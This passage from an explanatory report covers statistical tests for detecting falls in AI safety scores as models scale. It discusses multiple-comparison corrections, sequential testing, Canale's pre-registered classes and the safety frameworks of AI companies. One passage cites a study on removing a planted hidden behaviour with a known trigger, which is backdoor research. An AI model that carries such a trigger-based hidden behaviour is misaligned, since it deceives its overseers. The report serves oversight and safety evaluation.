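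The last row shows the threshold that minimises the expected loss, instead of one based on the 5 percent convention. If a missed reversal counts as a loss of 2, the developer scales unless the score falls by more than 2.5 points. If it counts as a loss of 10, the developer scales only if the score rises by at least 1 point. Neither threshold is close to those of the two tests, one of which requires a fall of 4.9 points to stop and the other a rise of about 2.8 points to proceed.

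These values are hard to estimate, and a developer under commercial pressure has a reason to set M too low. If the developer writes down its estimates, other people can at least challenge them.

### Testing many metrics

Developers usually measure many kinds of safety. If a developer runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, and safety has not fallen on any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

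Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm to 5 percent. With 20 tests, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/20, the second with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The method works however the metrics are correlated, which matters because they are all measured on the same few trained models. Kadadekar used it for 11 tests of refusal, so the smallest p-value had to be below 0.0045 to count as significant.

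The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported falls that are false. The tester finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/20, then reports the falls with the k smallest p-values. The standard version assumes the tests are independent or positively correlated.

Suppose the five smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.002, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.1. Without a correction, the developer reports five falls. Benjamini-Hochberg leaves four and Holm leaves two. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a list of problems to investigate, where a few false leads do little harm. Holm is better if any single reported fall would stop the next training run.

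Both methods reduce power. At Holm's first threshold of 0.0025, the power to detect a 3-point fall drops from 94 to 67 percent with prompt noise only, and from 26 to 4 percent with run noise of 2 points. A developer who scales unless a test finds a fall could therefore make scaling easier by adding irrelevant metrics to the list. Naming one or two primary metrics in advance prevents this.

Non-inferiority tests need no correction for multiple comparisons if the developer requires all 20 metrics to pass, because a model with an unacceptable fall on any metric has at most a 5 percent chance of passing on that metric. However, this requirement also makes safe models more likely to fail. With prompt noise only, a model that is truly 1 point safer on each of 20 independent metrics passes all of them just 60 percent of the time.

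### Testing again after each new size

A developer who tests for a fall after each new model has the same problem, because the chance of a false alarm grows with each test. If the tests were independent, five of them at the 5 percent level would give about a 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 percent among the planned tests in advance, and the shares need not be equal. With equal shares, the chance of detecting the example's fall was 82 percent with prompt noise only and 9 percent with run noise of 2 points. When the largest models matter most, the developer can instead give the first four steps 0.25 percent each and the last step 4 percent, which raises those figures to 93 and 23 percent.

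Testing the same two models repeatedly can also raise the false alarm rate. If a tester adds prompts in five equal batches, runs an ordinary two-sided test after each, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the false alarm rate is about 14 percent. Sequential methods account for the repeated tests.

In one such method, the tester calculates how probable each new batch of data would be if safety had fallen by 3 points, then divides that by how probable it would be if safety had not changed. The tester multiplies these ratios together and reports a fall once the product reaches 20. If safety has not fallen, the product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester checks.

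With prompt noise only, the drop from 92 to 89 gives a ratio of about 190, well past the limit, but with run noise of 2 points the ratio is 1.7. The developer would need about six separately trained pairs of models, each showing a 3-point drop, to reach 20. The developer can't simply multiply the ratios for successive steps of one ladder, because each step shares a model with the next.

### Canale's four classes

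A report that allows only "reversal" and "no reversal" as findings hides how often the data can't settle the question. Canale avoids this by defining four classes before seeing the results. The classes are based on α, the exponent for how safety effort grows with model size, with a margin of 0.1 on either side of 1.

| Class | 95 percent interval for α |
|---|---|
| Scaling helps | Entirely below 0.9 |
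| Keeps pace | Entirely between 0.9 and 1.1 |
| Alignment debt | Entirely above 1.1 |
| Undetermined | Anything else |

Canale widens the intervals to account for running several analyses, and this changed the classification of one task. In that task, classifiers judged the length of words, and the exponent was 0.49. The ordinary interval, 0.19 to 0.78, would have put the task in the "scaling helps" class. The widened interval reached 0.93, so the task was classed as "undetermined".

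When the trigger was known, the estimate for removing a planted hidden behaviour was 1.01, almost exactly the value for keeping pace. But the interval ran from −0.15 to 2.17, so Canale didn't classify the result as keeping pace. Using the estimate alone would have made the result look precise, even though the data ruled out very little.

Canale's full protocol also requires a class to hold for two different measures of effort and with two kinds of evaluator, one fixed and one that grows with the model. Neither of Canale's studies met that standard, so their classes follow simpler rules registered in advance. The class can also depend on the target. When Canale replaced a fixed target for false answers with half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57 and the class changed from "scaling helps" to "undetermined".

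A developer could classify a change in safety score in a similar way. If the 90 percent interval for the change lies entirely above −2 points, the model passes. If it lies entirely below zero, the developer reports a fall. Otherwise, the result is undetermined. A small, precisely measured fall could meet both conditions, so the developer has to decide beforehand which one takes priority.

With run noise of 2 points, the interval is −7.9 to +1.9 for the step from 92 to 89, and −3.85 to +5.85 for the step from 92 to 93. Both intervals include zero, so both steps are undetermined.

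### What company frameworks require

AI companies' published safety frameworks are mostly designed to detect whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, not whether a safety score has started to fall. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR noted in the first edition that every policy it studied used capability thresholds.

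Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy doesn't include a test for a safety trend, a statistical margin or a required number of training runs.

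The only trend it defines is the pace of AI progress. A threshold for automated research is met if progress reaches twice both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations, and AI plausibly caused much of the increase. Anthropic revised this definition in July 2026 and acknowledges that it has been difficult to put into practice.

An earlier version tied testing more closely to scaling. From October 2024, Anthropic called for a full assessment whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements made after training. In the example ladder, each step would have required an assessment if every model trained on the same amount of text.

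The first version also called for a safety buffer covering a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic (2026) reports that it did not design its evaluations in one area to establish that buffer, because its techniques could not predict the effects of further scaling confidently enough. It dropped the fixed buffer and relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, requires evaluations before deployment and allows them during development. Evaluators compare the results with performance levels set in advance, then make a judgment based on all the evidence. The framework calls for "appropriate safety margins" but gives no number for them, and its rules for assessing risk don't specify a trend test or a number of runs.

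Under the framework, OpenAI has sometimes reversed the burden of proof by treating a model as having crossed a capability threshold when the company could not rule this out. This reasoning resembles a non-inferiority test, though without a stated margin or error rate. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company applied it to a model called Astra in August 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, after more evaluations, the company concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

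Such caution can interrupt training and require more computation. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that the company paused some frontier training that month. Constantin (2026) puts the extra computation for its new monitoring at about 20 percent in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague not involved in writing the safety argument must write a dissent, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. A trend test would fit well in that documentation.

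### A protocol to fix before training the next model

For the example ladder, a developer considering model 7 could write down the following before training it:

1. **The score.** Choose one primary safety score and keep its prompts, judge and test settings the same for every model. List all other metrics as secondary and choose their correction.
2. **The comparison and margin.** Compare the newest model with the safest smaller one. State the margin in points and as an increase in unsafe responses, and explain why that increase would be acceptable.
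3. **The noise.** State the run noise, where the estimate came from and how many training runs each of the two sizes will have. Use a value towards the top of its plausible range, because underestimating the noise makes passing too easy.
4. **The error rates.** Set them from the estimated costs of a missed reversal and a needless delay, and divide them among all the planned tests.
5. **The response to each result.** Decide what happens after a pass, a fall or an undetermined result. The last might lead to more training runs of model 5, followed by one retest, with no scaling if the result is still undetermined.
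6. **The next check.** Apply the same rule to model 7 before releasing it, and have someone outside the training team review any departure from the plan.

A plan like this allows extra measurements and lets readers see which ones were added. When Canale added two training runs after the odd result at 72 billion parameters, the paper listed them as a deviation and reported the exponent both as registered (0.89) and with the new runs (0.83). The class was "undetermined" in both cases.
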